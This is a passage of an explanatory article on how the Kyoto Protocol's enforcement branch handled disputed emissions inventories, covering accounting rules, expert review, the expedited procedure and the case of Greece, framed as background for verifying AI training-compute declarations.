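# Kyoto Protocol enforcement cases over emissions inventories and disputed data, and their lessons for compute declarations

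## What states had to report and who checked it

The Kyoto Protocol is a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions that governments adopted in Kyoto, Japan, in December 1997 and that entered into force on 16 February 2005. It set binding emission limits for industrialised and former communist states. The treaty's term for them is Annex I Parties, after the annex of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) that lists them. Under Article 3 of the *Kyoto Protocol*, these states together had to bring their emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012, the first commitment period. Individual targets varied. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount*, which the convention's secretariat issued in 2008, gives cuts of 8 per cent for Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia, 6 per cent for Canada and 5 per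 cent for Croatia, while Ukraine had only to stay at its starting level. (Greece was also one of fifteen European Community members that divided up their joint target afresh by a separate agreement.)

A state that emitted more than its limit could still comply by buying emission units from another state, if it kept its accounts to a common standard. International reviewers checked those accounts every year. If they found a fault that the state did not correct, or if the state rejected their figures, the matter went to the enforcement branch, the ten-member half of the treaty's Compliance Committee, which could suspend the state from trading. The UNFCCC lists twelve proceedings before the branch against eleven states, with Ukraine appearing twice. Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Slovakia had to defend their accounts there before anyone could determine whether they had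 stayed within their limits.

The same kind of dispute could arise under a treaty on artificial intelligence. Such a treaty might limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and would then need a way to assess the figures that developers or states declare.

### Units, registries and the reserve

Each state's limit took the form of a stock of tradable units, its assigned amount. The formula is in a package of decisions that the treaty's members adopted at their first meeting, in Montreal in late 2005, and that includes UNFCCC's *Modalities, rules and guidelines for emissions trading under Article 17* (2005):

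assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

The base year was normally 1990, though former communist states could choose another. One unit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts the greenhouse gases on one scale by their warming effect. A state that emitted 100 million tonnes (Mt) in its base year and had a target of 92 per cent of that level therefore received 460 million units for the five years. At the end, it had to retire one unit for every tonne it had emitted. It could sell spare units.

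Errors in the accounts were therefore worth money. If that state overstated its base year by 1 Mt, it gained 4.6 million units it was not entitled to. If it understated its emissions in one of the five years by 1 Mt, it freed a million units for sale. Those errors also affected the group's total emissions, because a unit counted in full for whoever bought it. Trading between Annex I Parties only redistributes a fixed total, so a seller with a false surplus lets a buyer emit more, and the group exceeds its limit while every member appears to comply.

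Each state had to track its units in a national registry, an electronic ledger of the units it issued, held, transferred, cancelled and retired. Every unit had a serial number and could be in only one account in one registry at a time. The secretariat ran a central computer system, the international transaction log, which checked each proposed transfer before the registries completed it. The log checked for units that a state had already cancelled or retired, units that existed in two registries at once, and states that were not eligible to trade.

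It also checked the seller's commitment period reserve, the minimum holding that stopped a state from selling units it would later need. The reserve was the lower of 90 per cent of the assigned amount and "100 per cent of five times its most recently reviewed inventory". If the state with 460 million units had latest reviewed emissions of 60 Mt a year, 90 per cent of its assigned amount would be 414 million and five times its emissions would be 300 million. Its reserve would therefore be 300 million, and it could sell 160 million units. If the review had put emissions at 65 Mt, the reserve would have been 325 million and the state could have sold only 135 million. For a state with a large surplus, the emissions figure therefore set how much it could sell, years before the final accounting. When a new calculation raised the required reserve above what a state held, the state had 30 days from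 the secretariat's notice to make up the difference.

### The inventory and the system behind it

The emissions figure came from the inventory, a state's yearly account of its greenhouse gas emissions and removals (the gases taken up by forests and soils), by source and by gas. Each state had to submit its inventory by 15 April, as a set of standard tables and a written report explaining the methods. Very little in an inventory is measured directly. For most sources, compilers multiply activity data, such as tonnes of coal burned or head of cattle, by an emission factor, the average amount of gas emitted per unit of activity. States had to use methods published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Its standard of good practice called for estimates that were neither too high nor too low as far as anyone could judge, with uncertainty reduced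 as far as possible. Reviewers could establish whether a country had followed the methods, but rarely what it had really emitted.

That is one reason why the treaty regulated the institutions that produced the figures as well as the figures themselves. UNFCCC's *Guidelines for national systems under Article 5, paragraph 1* (2005) define a national system as all the institutional, legal and procedural arrangements within a state for estimating its emissions and removals and for reporting and archiving the results. States had to have one in place a year before the commitment period began. Each state had to name a single body with overall responsibility for the inventory, divide up the work of collecting data and choosing methods, write a quality-control plan, and keep an archive that reviewers could consult. It also had to "ensure sufficient capacity" to do all this on time, including arrangements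 for the technical competence of the staff.

These duties specify what the system must achieve and leave the state to choose how. There is no numerical threshold for sufficient capacity, so a reviewer has to judge it. The guidelines also distinguish what a state "shall" do from what it "should" do. A state "shall" ensure sufficient capacity, but it only "should" have the inventory checked before submission by people who had no part in compiling it, preferably an independent third party. A state that skipped this check could expect a recommendation but no case against it.

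### Eligibility to trade

Eligibility meant a state's right to take part in emissions trading and in the two schemes that gave credits for emission-reducing projects abroad. For trading, decision 11/CMP.1 (the eleventh decision of the Montreal meeting) sets six requirements:

1. The state is a Party to the Kyoto Protocol.
2. Its assigned amount is on record, calculated by the agreed method.
3. It has a national system that meets the guidelines.
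4. It has a national registry that meets the guidelines.
5. It has submitted the most recent inventory due, with both the report and the tables, in line with the guidelines.
6. It submits the yearly information on its assigned amount and makes the correct additions and subtractions.

For the first commitment period, the quality test in the fifth requirement covered energy, industry, solvents, agriculture and waste. It did not cover forests and other land use, where estimates are least certain, though states still had to submit figures for them.

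A state automatically became eligible to trade 16 months after submitting its initial report, unless the enforcement branch had found against it by then. In that report, the state calculated its assigned amount and described its national system and registry. Once eligible, it stayed eligible until the branch decided otherwise. According to UNFCCC's manual, the 16 months allowed 12 for expert review and four for any proceedings before the branch. Delay therefore favoured the state, because it could start trading before a late review or ruling was finished.

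### When an inventory failed by the numbers

Most of the six requirements call for judgement, but decision 15/CMP.1 sets five tests for the inventory, and a state that failed any one of them failed the requirement. Three of the tests depend on adjustments, which are estimates that reviewers substitute for a state's missing or faulty figures. These estimates are deliberately cautious, meaning that they err against the state's interest, so they lower recorded emissions in the base year and raise them in the commitment period.

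| Test | The inventory fails if |
|---|---|
| Lateness | the state has not submitted it complete within six weeks of the due date |
| Missing source | it has no estimate for a source category that made up 7 per cent or more of the state's emissions in the latest reviewed inventory to cover that source |
| Single year | adjusted emissions exceed submitted emissions by more than 7 per cent in any year of the commitment period |
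| Cumulative | the yearly percentages from the single-year test, added together for all years reviewed so far, come to more than 20 |
| Repeated fault | reviewers have adjusted the same key source category, one worth 2 per cent or more of emissions, three years running |

Suppose a state reports 60 Mt for 2008 and the reviewers, after replacing some faulty estimates, arrive at 65 Mt. The 5 Mt excess is 8.3 per cent of the submitted figure, so the inventory fails the single-year test. It would have passed at 64.2 Mt, exactly 7 per cent above the submitted figure.

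The cumulative test adds up the yearly percentages to catch a state that is wrong by a moderate amount every year. A state with an excess of 6 per cent each year passes the single-year test, but its running total goes 6, 12, 18, 24, and it fails the cumulative test at the fourth review. Over all five years, a state fails if its excess averages more than 4 per cent.

In the test for repeated faults, a key source category is one that strongly affects the national emissions total or its trend. The test did not apply to a state that had asked before 2008 for help with the problem from the facilitative branch, the advisory half of the Compliance Committee, and was receiving that help.

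The three tests based on adjustments applied only to inventories for 2008 to 2012, the first of which was not due until April 2010. Before then, a state could break the rules by submitting an inventory late or omitting a source, but it could not lose its eligibility under these tests, however bad its estimates were. A case against a state in those years had to rest mainly on the requirements without numerical thresholds, especially those for the national system and the registry.

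### Expert review

Expert review teams checked what states reported. The secretariat assembled a team for each task from a roster of specialists, who were nominated by governments but served in a personal capacity. Reviewers could not review their own country, or a country that had nominated or was funding them. Each team had two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I Party and one from a non-Annex I Party, and a team with exactly the same members could not review the same state two years in a row. Under the UNFCCC's review guidelines, teams also had to refrain from any political judgement.

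Expert reviews of a state's submission took three forms. In a desk review, the experts worked from their home countries. In a centralised review, they met in one place. In an in-country review, they travelled to the state, interviewed the staff who compiled the inventory and went through the records. Every state received a visit as part of the initial review, which came before the commitment period and covered the base year, the assigned amount, the national system and the registry. Each state received at least one more visit between 2008 and 2012. A team that suspected a problem could ask for an extra visit, but it had to give its reasons and a list of questions in advance. All visits needed the state's consent.

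The rules on missing evidence partly made up for the apparent weakness of relying on consent. If a state failed to provide the data that reviewers needed to assess an estimate, the team had to assume that the state had not prepared the estimate according to the IPCC's methods, so withholding data could lead to an adjustment. A state could mark data as confidential and explain the legal basis, but once the team had promised to protect the data, the state had to provide it in a form that let the experts do their assessment.

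Reviewers compared the tables with the written report, each year's figures with earlier years', and national activity data with outside sources where they could. To check registries, they ran a standard set of electronic tests with sample data against a test version of the transaction log, and visited only if the tests could not identify the problem.

The guidelines gave the state several chances to respond. In the annual inventory review, the team checked that the submission was complete and sent a draft status report within four weeks. By week 25 after the due date, it had to list every problem it had found and mark those that would need an adjustment. The state then had six weeks to comment and could send revised estimates. The team had eight more weeks to write a draft report, with adjustments where the state had not corrected the problem. The state had four weeks to respond to the draft,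 and the team had another four to finish the report. The full schedule was 47 weeks, within an overall limit of one year. The review of a national system after a country visit was similar and also gave the state two chances to reply.

Most problems were meant to end at the review stage, with a correction or a recommendation for the following year. A problem became a question of implementation, the formal term for an issue that opens a case, only if the state had used up its opportunities to correct it and it both concerned a mandatory requirement and affected the fulfilment of the state's commitments. The review team then listed it in the final report, which went to the Compliance Committee. A late submission or a missing major source could reach the committee sooner, in the status report on the first check. Neither the committee nor the secretariat could start a case on its own initiative.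 Only a review team or a state could raise a question, and a state could raise one about itself or another state.

Disputed adjustments also went to the committee. A state that disagreed with an adjustment had to reject it and give reasons within the comment period, and the team forwarded the objection with its own recommendation. Under the guidelines, failing to reply counted as acceptance.

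## The expedited procedure from expert report to suspension

UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the annex to decision 27/CMP.1, sets out what happened after a review team raised a question. Governments negotiated the text in Marrakech in 2001 and adopted it in Montreal four years later. Section IX contains the enforcement branch's ordinary timetable, and Section X contains a shorter one, the expedited procedure, for questions about eligibility to trade. The eligibility requirements covered nearly every part of a state's accounts, so a question about the accounts normally followed the expedited procedure.

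The procedure was expedited because the ordinary timetable could run for about eight months, twice the time set aside for proceedings before a state became eligible automatically. By the end of those eight months, a state with defective accounts might already have been trading for several months.

### Who sat on the branch and how they voted

The meeting of the Parties, the conference of the treaty's member states, elected the ten members and an alternate for each. One member came from each of the five regional groups of the United Nations, one from the small island developing states, two from Annex I Parties and two from other states. Members normally served four-year terms, with no more than two in a row, and sat as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The rules required them to have legal experience, which they did not require of the facilitative branch. Members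 did not need experience compiling or reviewing inventories, so they relied heavily on the review teams on technical points.

Governments had fought over these seats, according to *Report to CAN on Compliance Section of Marrakech Accords* (Wiser, 2001), written for the Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups. Members of the Umbrella Group, a bloc that included Japan, Canada, Russia and Australia, had wanted a majority for Annex I Parties, arguing that only those states could face proceedings. Developing countries won the regional formula instead, and Wiser presents the voting rule as the safeguard that should calm Annex I fears of political decisions.

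Under that rule, eight of the ten members had to be present, and they had to try for consensus first. If they failed, a decision needed three quarters of the votes cast, including a majority of the Annex I members voting and a majority of the other members voting. Abstentions did not count as votes.

The regional formula normally produced four members from Annex I Parties and six from elsewhere. If all ten voted, a three-quarters majority required eight votes, so any three members could block a decision. The double majority mattered only for the Annex I members, two of whom could block a decision alone because the other two were not a majority of four. A deadlock would have helped the state, which kept its eligibility unless the branch found against it.

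### From the review report to the decision to proceed

A case reached the Compliance Committee when the secretariat forwarded the review report, with any written comments from the state. The committee's bureau (the chairpersons and vice-chairpersons of its two branches) then allocated the question to one branch. The annex sets no time limit for this step. The bureau took eight days for Greece and two for Canada, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008).

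The enforcement branch then had two weeks for a preliminary examination, instead of the three allowed in the ordinary procedure. It had to check that the question was supported by sufficient information, was not "de minimis or ill-founded" (too small to matter, or without a proper basis), and was based on the requirements of the Protocol. This was a low bar, since the branch only had to decide whether there was a case to answer, not yet whether the state had broken a rule. A question that a state raised about itself was exempt from this test.

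If the branch decided to proceed, it sent the state a notice setting out the question and the information it was based on. The state's deadlines started when it received the notice. If the branch decided not to proceed, it had to inform the state, and the secretariat had to publish the decision.

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Expedited procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks from receipt of the question | 2 weeks from receipt of the question |
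| Written submission by the state | 10 weeks from the notice | 4 weeks from the notice |
| Request for a hearing | 10 weeks from the notice | 2 weeks from the notice |
| Hearing | within 4 weeks of the request or the submission, whichever is later | within 2 weeks of the request or the submission, whichever is later |
| Preliminary finding, or decision not to proceed further | within 4 weeks of the submission or of the hearing, or within 14 weeks of the notice if there is no submission, whichever is latest | within 6 weeks of the notice or 2 weeks of the hearing, whichever is shorter |
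| Further written submission | 10 weeks from notice of the finding | 4 weeks from notice of the finding |
| Final decision | 4 weeks from the further submission | 2 weeks from the further submission |

If everyone used all the time allowed and the state asked for a hearing, the ordinary procedure took 35 weeks and the expedited one 14, not counting allocation and the delivery of notices. The expedited procedure therefore fitted within the four months left after the expert review. Most of the reduction came from the state's time for its two written submissions, which fell from 20 weeks to eight. Real cases could stay close to this schedule. In the case of Greece, 108 days, a little over 15 weeks, passed between the committee's receipt of the question and the final decision.

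### Hearing, preliminary finding and final decision

At the hearing, the state could present its views and bring its own expert witnesses. The hearing was public unless the branch decided to close part or all of it. Members could question the state at the hearing or in writing at any time. The ordinary rules gave a state six weeks to answer, but in an expedited case that period applied only if it did not delay the branch's decisions. The state's representatives had to leave before the members drafted and adopted a decision.

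The branch then either adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance or decided not to proceed further, which ended the case. It had to give reasons either way. A preliminary finding did not yet suspend the state. The state had four weeks to reply, and if it didn't, the branch had to confirm the finding immediately. If it did, the branch had two weeks to consider the reply and issue a final decision specifying which parts of the finding it confirmed.

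Section IX lets the enforcement branch extend that section's time limits when the circumstances of a case warrant it. Section X has no such clause for the expedited limits. However, the enforcement branch could refer a question to the facilitative branch at any time.

### What the branch could take into account

The branch had no inspectors and could not collect its own data. It relied on reports from the expert review teams and the treaty's governing bodies, and on information from the state concerned, any other state that had raised the question, and the facilitative branch. Intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations could submit factual and technical information but could not start a case.

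Enforcement branch members could see documents from the review process as well as the finished report. UNFCCC's *List of issues for enforcement branch stocktaking exercise* (2008), a background note on the branch's first two cases, lists 14 documents from the review of Greece and nine from the review of Canada, including the reviewers' questions, the two governments' answers, and comments on the draft reports. Members could therefore follow how a disagreement had developed and check whether the reviewers had dealt with the state's replies.

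The branch had to give the state all the information it considered, indicate which parts it had considered, and let the state comment in writing. The public was also entitled to see this information, subject to confidentiality rules, but the branch could withhold what the state had supplied until the decision became final. Wiser attributes that exception to Russia, which had asked for tighter restrictions. At first, the secretariat gave the background documents on Greece and Canada to members but not to observers or the public. In October 2008, the branch affirmed that the secretariat must publish every document the branch considered (UNFCCC, *Report on the meeting*, 2008).

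The branch could also seek expert advice. In Croatia's case it asked for advice on the "content and basis" of the review report itself, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The committee warned in 2008 that outside experts had no legal immunity for what they told the branches, and asked governments to consider this in their talks on immunity.

At the same October meeting, the branch clarified that its earlier decisions did not bind it in later cases. It also agreed that a member who voted against a decision could explain the vote in an annex to the meeting report.

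### Disputes over adjustments

When a state rejected the reviewers' replacement figures, the branch had 12 weeks from receiving written notice of the disagreement to decide whether to apply the adjustment. Losing did not in itself make the state non-compliant, but the adjusted figure entered its accounts and counted towards the numerical tests for the inventory.

The annex covered this procedure in one paragraph, with no timetable for submissions or hearings. Governments added a timetable only in November 2013, after the first commitment period had ended, in UNFCCC's *Decision 8/CMP.9 Compliance Committee* (2013). The bureau now has seven days to have the secretariat notify the state and the members. The state then has four weeks to make a written submission and to request a hearing if it wants one. The hearing must take place within four weeks of the request or the submission, whichever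 is later. The branch must decide within 11 weeks of the notice or three weeks of the hearing, whichever is shorter. Because there is no preliminary finding, the state gets one round of argument instead of the two it would get in an eligibility case. The state can end the dispute at any point before the decision by accepting the reviewers' figures.

If a review report contains both a disputed adjustment and a question about eligibility, the 2013 rule lets the branch extend the time limits for the adjustment and run the two procedures together. The branch must still settle the adjustment no later than its final decision on eligibility.

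### The consequences and how much choice the branch had

Under Section XV, any breach of the accounting and reporting duties in Articles 5 and 7 of the Protocol led to a declaration of non-compliance and a plan. If a state failed an eligibility requirement, the branch had to suspend its eligibility. An inventory case could easily involve all three consequences, because the duty to have a proper national system was also a condition of trading.

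The state had three months to submit its plan, or longer if the branch agreed. The plan had to analyse the causes of the problem, list the measures the state intended to take, and set a timetable of no more than 12 months. The state then had to submit regular progress reports. Japan had pressed negotiators to drop or weaken the plan requirement. According to Wiser, it succeeded in making the reports "regular" instead of quarterly and in removing a clause that would have let the branch impose further consequences based on them. Under the final text, a suspended state that fell behind with its repairs stayed suspended for longer, but the rules contained no heavier penalty for the delay.

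In the declaration and the plan, the branch was supposed to take account of "the cause, type, degree and frequency" of a breach, which could affect what it asked for and by when. Those words do not appear in the paragraph on suspension, under which the branch "shall suspend" a state that does not meet one or more of the requirements. It could not impose a fine, a partial suspension or a suspension on probation. It could use its judgement earlier, when deciding whether a national system fell short of the guidelines or whether a fault was too small to pursue. That finding mattered a great deal, because once the branch had held that a requirement was not met, a modest institutional failing led to the same suspension as a grave one.

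A suspended state "cannot sell and transfer credits, and cannot acquire any credits", according to a UNFCCC information note on Croatia's case, although how much this affected the state depended on its plans to trade. A state that had exceeded its emission limit lost only the right to sell, but it also had 1.3 tonnes deducted from its next assigned amount for each tonne of excess, and had to explain in a plan how it would meet its next target.

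Whether any of this was legally binding was disputed. Article 18 of the Protocol allowed "binding consequences" only by amendment, and governments had adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision. This objection applied less to suspension than to the 1.3-tonne deduction because, as Wiser notes, the separate trading rules required every state to accept the branch's authority to check its eligibility. Suspension was also easy to carry out, because the central transaction log checked for ineligible states before a transfer could go through.

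### Getting eligibility back

Suspension had no fixed end. A state could request reinstatement through an expert review team or directly from the branch. If a review team reported that the problem no longer existed, the branch had to reinstate the state unless it disagreed, in which case it had to open a new expedited procedure. If the state applied directly, the branch had to decide "as soon as possible" whether to reinstate it or open the expedited procedure.

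Earlier drafts contained little more than the phrase "as soon as possible". Most of the Umbrella Group demanded fuller rules at Marrakech, and Wiser reads the resulting rules as creating a presumption in favour of reinstatement.

Greece applied directly on 27 October 2008, and the branch restored its eligibility by electronic vote 17 days later, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2009). The branch still used reviewers under this direct route. A review team had visited Greece in September, and the branch's chairperson had told the October meeting to expect a decision on eligibility shortly after the team reported.

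### Appeals

Only the state that had lost could appeal, and only against a decision relating to Article 3, paragraph 1, which required it to keep emissions within its assigned amount. It had to argue that it had been denied due process. As the rule was worded, a state therefore could not appeal against a suspension based only on a defective national system or registry, or use an appeal to reopen a technical judgement itself.

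Appeals went to the meeting of the Parties, a political body. The state had 45 days to lodge an appeal, and the Parties had to consider it at their next session. They could override the decision by three quarters of the votes cast, but they could not substitute their own ruling, so the case then went back to the enforcement branch. The original decision stood during the appeal, as the European Union had insisted. Developing countries had wanted a right of appeal so that the branch would not be wholly independent of the member states, but the high voting threshold limited this check. UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) records that Croatia lodged an appeal in January 2010. The Parties did not finish considering it at that year's session.

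### The rule changes of 2008

The cases of Greece and Canada exposed gaps in the procedure within months. The committee's rules had no method for counting deadlines, which matters when a state has two weeks to ask for a hearing. There was also no procedure for assessing a plan, and it was unclear whether the state could attend when the branch discussed one. Greece submitted its plan on 16 July 2008. The branch considered it almost 12 weeks later, at its October meeting, and sent it back for revision.

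The timing of hearings was even more awkward. A state could request a hearing up to two weeks after the notice, and its written submission was due by the end of the fourth week. The branch had to hold the hearing within two weeks of the request or the submission, whichever came later. If a state requested a hearing on the last permitted day and then filed no submission, the branch would have had to hold the hearing at the end of the fourth week, on the same day it learned that no submission was coming. If the state filed its submission on the last day, the hearing could fall as late as the end of the sixth week, when the preliminary finding was also due.

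Sebastian Oberthür, who chaired the branch, took a set of amendments to the meeting of the Parties in Poznań that December and stressed due process, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 December 2008* (2008). Governments adopted most of them in UNFCCC's *Decision 4/CMP.4 Compliance Committee* (2008):

- **Time periods.** The day of the triggering event does not count. A period in weeks ends on the same day of the week as that event, or on the next working day if it would end on a weekend or an official holiday, including a national holiday when the deadline is the state's.
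- **Plans.** A plan must cover each required element in a separate section and answer any specific points in the final decision. The branch must try to assess it within four weeks, and must ask whether the plan, if carried out, is likely to cure the problem.
- **Representation.** The state may send representatives to meetings on its plan, its progress reports and its reinstatement. Governments added meetings on disputed adjustments, which the committee had not proposed.

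The committee had also proposed a rule that would have let the branch hold the hearing and adopt its preliminary finding at one meeting, within two weeks of the due date for the written submission. If the state announced in time that it would make no submission, the two weeks would have run from the deadline for requesting a hearing. The text that governments adopted does not include this rule. The branch had already worked this way with Greece and Canada, and it continued to do so. Croatia filed its submission on 9 October 2009, had its hearing in Bangkok on 11 October and received a preliminary finding against it on 13 October.

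## Greece and the continuity of its inventory staff

Greece was the first state to come before the enforcement branch, in a case about its arrangements for compiling emissions inventories rather than how much it had emitted. An expert review team that visited Athens in April 2007 considered the Greek inventory consistent with the reporting rules and the IPCC's good practice. But the organisation that had compiled the inventory was leaving, and the government had not decided who would compile the next one.

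### The handover in Athens

From 2003, the environment ministry contracted the National Observatory of Athens, a research institute, to do the technical work on the inventory. The observatory estimated the emissions, filled in the tables and wrote the report, and the ministry approved and submitted the results. Politi (2008), in *Hellenic Climate Change Policy/Implementation*, told the branch on Greece's behalf that the contract also required the observatory to train ministry staff and hand over its archives so that the ministry could continue the work without it.

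Greece had described this arrangement in its initial report of December 2006. The review team arrived on 23 April 2007 and learned the same day that the observatory's mandate had ended (Politi dates the end of the contract to May). Paul Filliger of Switzerland, the team's specialist on national systems, recorded what followed for the branch in *National System Greece* (2008). On 24 April, the team asked what arrangements would keep the inventory going, how the observatory would pass on its knowledge, and how Greece would make sure that a new organisation met the same standards. It also asked for a meeting that week with the staff now responsible. Three days later, the team told the Greek officials that it could not decide whether their national system met the requirements until it had answers.

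On 28 April, the last day of the visit, the ministry replied that its own Division of Atmospheric Pollution Control now had technical responsibility for the inventories. It named the three-member committee that would approve them but did not say who would prepare them, what qualifications those staff had or how they would learn the work from the observatory. The reviewers did not meet the new staff before the visit ended.

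In June, Greece sent a new organisation chart in which the ministry replaced the observatory, along with a copy of its April answer. In November, it sent more general statements, explained that the visit had fallen in a transitional period, and proposed that reviewers assess the system together with the next annual inventory. The team concluded that it still lacked the details and was not the right body to decide on the proposal. Filliger's record shows that Greece replied several times between April 2007 and February 2008, but without the information the reviewers had requested. According to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*, Greece sent no documented evidence in that period.

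Greece's next inventory was due by 15 April 2007. Greece submitted the written report on 23 November, more than seven months late, and the data tables four days later, according to the UNFCCC.

### From the question to the hearing

The review team's report, dated 28 December 2007, was 65 pages long, 46 of them technical assessment, according to *Introduction to the Initial Review Report of Greece* (Oinonen, 2008). The case was based on a single paragraph of that report, UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007), which listed one unresolved problem with three parts: whether Greece could maintain its institutions and procedures for the inventory, whether its staff had the necessary technical skills, and whether the system could deliver on time. The team had also adjusted some of Greece's emission estimates, but those adjustments were not part of the case.

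The UNFCCC Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) and the preliminary finding annexed to it give most of the dates:

| Date | Step | Days since receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2007 | The Compliance Committee receives the question | 0 |
| 7 January 2008 | The bureau allocates it to the enforcement branch | 7 |
| 22 January | The branch decides to proceed | 22 |
| 8 February | The branch agrees to invite four experts | 39 |
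| 11 February | Greece requests a hearing | 42 |
| 26 February | Greece files its written submission | 57 |
| 4–5 March | The branch hears Greece and the experts | 64–65 |
| 6 March | The branch adopts a preliminary finding | 66 |
| 8 April | Greece files its reply | 99 |
| 17 April | The branch adopts its final decision | 108 |

(The committee's annual report puts the allocation a day later, on 8 January.)

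All nine members present voted to proceed. The branch then invited William Kojo Agyemang-Bonsu of Ghana, Teemu Oinonen of Finland, Tatiana Tugui of Moldova and Filliger to advise it. Two of the four had served on the review team, so they were advising on their own report.

In the committee's annual report, UNFCCC reprinted the questions that the enforcement branch had put to the experts. The branch asked what a national system had to contain, what exactly was wrong with Greece's, and whether it had faults beyond the three the review team had listed. It also asked how the team had made its assessment, whether other teams used the same methods, what Greece should do to resolve the matter, and how anyone could check that it had done so.

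Some of these questions were about how to interpret the rules. The branch asked what standards existed for staff competence, what "capacity for timely performance" meant, and how other Annex I Parties ensured it.

### What Greece presented and how the experts judged it

Greece sent its deputy environment minister to the hearing in Bonn, and its delegation described how it had reorganised its inventory system since the reviewers' visit. The ministry kept overall responsibility and now had a climate team of five. The National Technical University of Athens had taken over the technical work, with a team of six led by a professor of chemical engineering. Other ministries had named contacts to supply data. Greece listed the people involved by name and presented a quality-control system, a central archive and a yearly timetable.

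Filliger told the branch that the submission of 26 February was the first detailed description of the new system he had seen. He called it very good and comprehensive and thought it answered most of the team's questions. But he could say nothing about whether the new people were able to do the job. He suggested another visit once they had submitted an inventory, at which reviewers should:

- find out whether the new team had all the information from the old one,
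- assess its capacity,
- check that the emission figures were consistent from year to year, which he considered the most important point,
- look for a plan for improving the inventory,
- compare the documentation with that of earlier reports, and
- examine the quality checks the team was carrying out.

Agyemang-Bonsu, who had not been on the review team, was more favourable. In its later reply, Greece (2008) quoted his conclusion that the system as presented "should be able to produce a reliable inventory". The two opinions are easier to reconcile than Greece suggested, because both experts thought the design was sound. Agyemang-Bonsu inferred from the design that the system would work, whereas Filliger wanted to see what the inventory team produced.

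Greece's timetable gave some support to Filliger's caution. It showed data collection starting in May of the year before submission, with the tables finished by January and the written report by April. But the ministry and the university signed their contract only in February 2008, about nine months into the cycle for the inventory due that April. Greece had not yet completed an inventory using the process it described at the hearing.

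### The preliminary finding

The branch adopted its preliminary finding by consensus the day after the hearing. It adopted three concerns from the experts who had served on the review team:

1. Greece had not made clear what arrangements would keep the inventory going, including who was responsible for what.
2. It had not explained how the observatory's knowledge would reach the new team.
3. The reviewers had been unable to meet the staff taking over, and so could not assess the arrangements for their competence.

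These concerns related to the first handover, from the observatory to the ministry, but the branch held that they applied equally to the second, from the ministry to the university. Greece had responded to doubts about one transition with a reorganisation that involved another, less than a year later. The branch acknowledged Greece's reported progress in clarifying roles and adding capacity, but it still had questions about staff competence, timeliness and whether the system would survive changes of personnel or contractor. It also noted how late the previous inventory had been.

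The branch found that Greece had not complied with the guidelines when the review team finished its report in December 2007, and that the information available in March was not enough to show that Greece had since resolved the problem. Once the branch had established a breach, any remaining doubt about whether Greece had fixed the problem counted against Greece, so the branch did not need proof that the new system was defective.

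To remove that doubt, the branch agreed with the expert advice that reviewers should return to Greece and examine the new system together with an inventory it had produced. Reviewing documents alone would not have resolved the third concern, because the reviewers needed to question the people doing the work. They also needed a new inventory so that they would have results to discuss with the staff.

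### Greece's reply

Greece objected first to the timing. It argued that a review to test its system could not take place soon, yet the branch had to rule shortly after considering Greece's reply, so Greece could not satisfy the test before the final decision. Greece described its position fairly. The expedited procedure did not let the branch wait, so it had to choose between clearing an untested system and suspending a state that might already have put things right. Waiting could also have let Greece become eligible to trade automatically in April 2008, 16 months after it submitted its initial report in December 2006.

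On the substance, Greece mainly argued that it had now submitted its 2008 inventory, so it was "self-proved" that the system was being maintained and that the staff were competent and able to perform on time. But when the branch received this reply on 8 April, Greece had submitted only the tables, on 7 April. It submitted the written report on 14 April, one day before the deadline. Greece also reported that the observatory had completed the transfer of knowledge with a seminar for the ministry and the university, and pointed out that the European Union's internal checks helped ensure complete and punctual inventories.

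Greece then complained of unequal treatment. It had gone through the review reports on other Annex I Parties and found states with unclear responsibilities, too few staff, missing quality controls, transitional arrangements or systems not yet fully set up. None of those problems had led to a case. In some instances, Greece wrote, reviewers had accepted draft regulations as evidence of improvement and asked only for an update in the next submission. Greece did not name the states in its reply, which makes the comparison hard to check. It was more specific about the hearing, where it said members had asked whether review teams applied a consistent approach and neither the secretariat nor the reviewers present could assure them that they did.

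Finally, Greece argued that the problem had limited consequences because it was on track to meet its emissions target. At the hearing, Politi had presented the ministry's forecast that emissions would average 152.4 Mt a year in 2008–2012 without further measures, against an allowance of 133.7 Mt, and that planned measures would save slightly more than the difference. But this forecast had no bearing on whether Greece could keep measuring its emissions, and checking it later would have required reliable inventories.

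### Why one punctual inventory was not enough

The branch confirmed its finding on 17 April, two days after the inventory deadline. In a single paragraph of reasons, it said that the timely submission of the 2008 inventory "by itself does not demonstrate compliance" with the guidelines for national systems, and that the initial review had been a thorough technical assessment under the agreed rules. It did not elaborate on the first point or respond to the comparison with other states.

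Greece's record is the best argument for distinguishing between delivering a report and having a system that can keep producing them. In April 2007, reviewers were satisfied with the last inventory the observatory had prepared, but the inventory due that month arrived seven months late. A sound inventory was evidence that the people who compiled it were competent and had the data they needed, but not that their successors would be competent or that the data and methods would remain available after the contract ended.

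The 2008 inventory was stronger evidence because it came from the new team and was on time. But it was a single result, produced while the branch was considering whether to suspend Greece, by a team that had just inherited its predecessor's working files. A state can meet one deadline under such pressure through exceptional effort, but the guidelines required it to maintain the capacity to meet every deadline, including after the next change of contractor. Nobody outside Greece had reviewed the inventory yet, so the branch knew only that Greece had submitted it.

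Eight members voted for the final decision and one, René Lefeber, voted against. Lefeber had joined the consensus on the preliminary finding six weeks earlier. The decision does not include his reasons, and the branch did not provide for published explanations of dissent until that October.

Greece's complaint about consistency had more effect outside its case than in it. At the same April meeting, the branch decided to bring it to the full Compliance Committee. The secretariat then prepared a paper on how review teams had assessed national systems. In October the committee told governments it was concerned about inconsistent reviews and a shortage of experts, which might seriously compromise the review functions its work depended on. Greece had identified a real weakness in the review process, but this did not make its own system compliant.

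### The rejected plan

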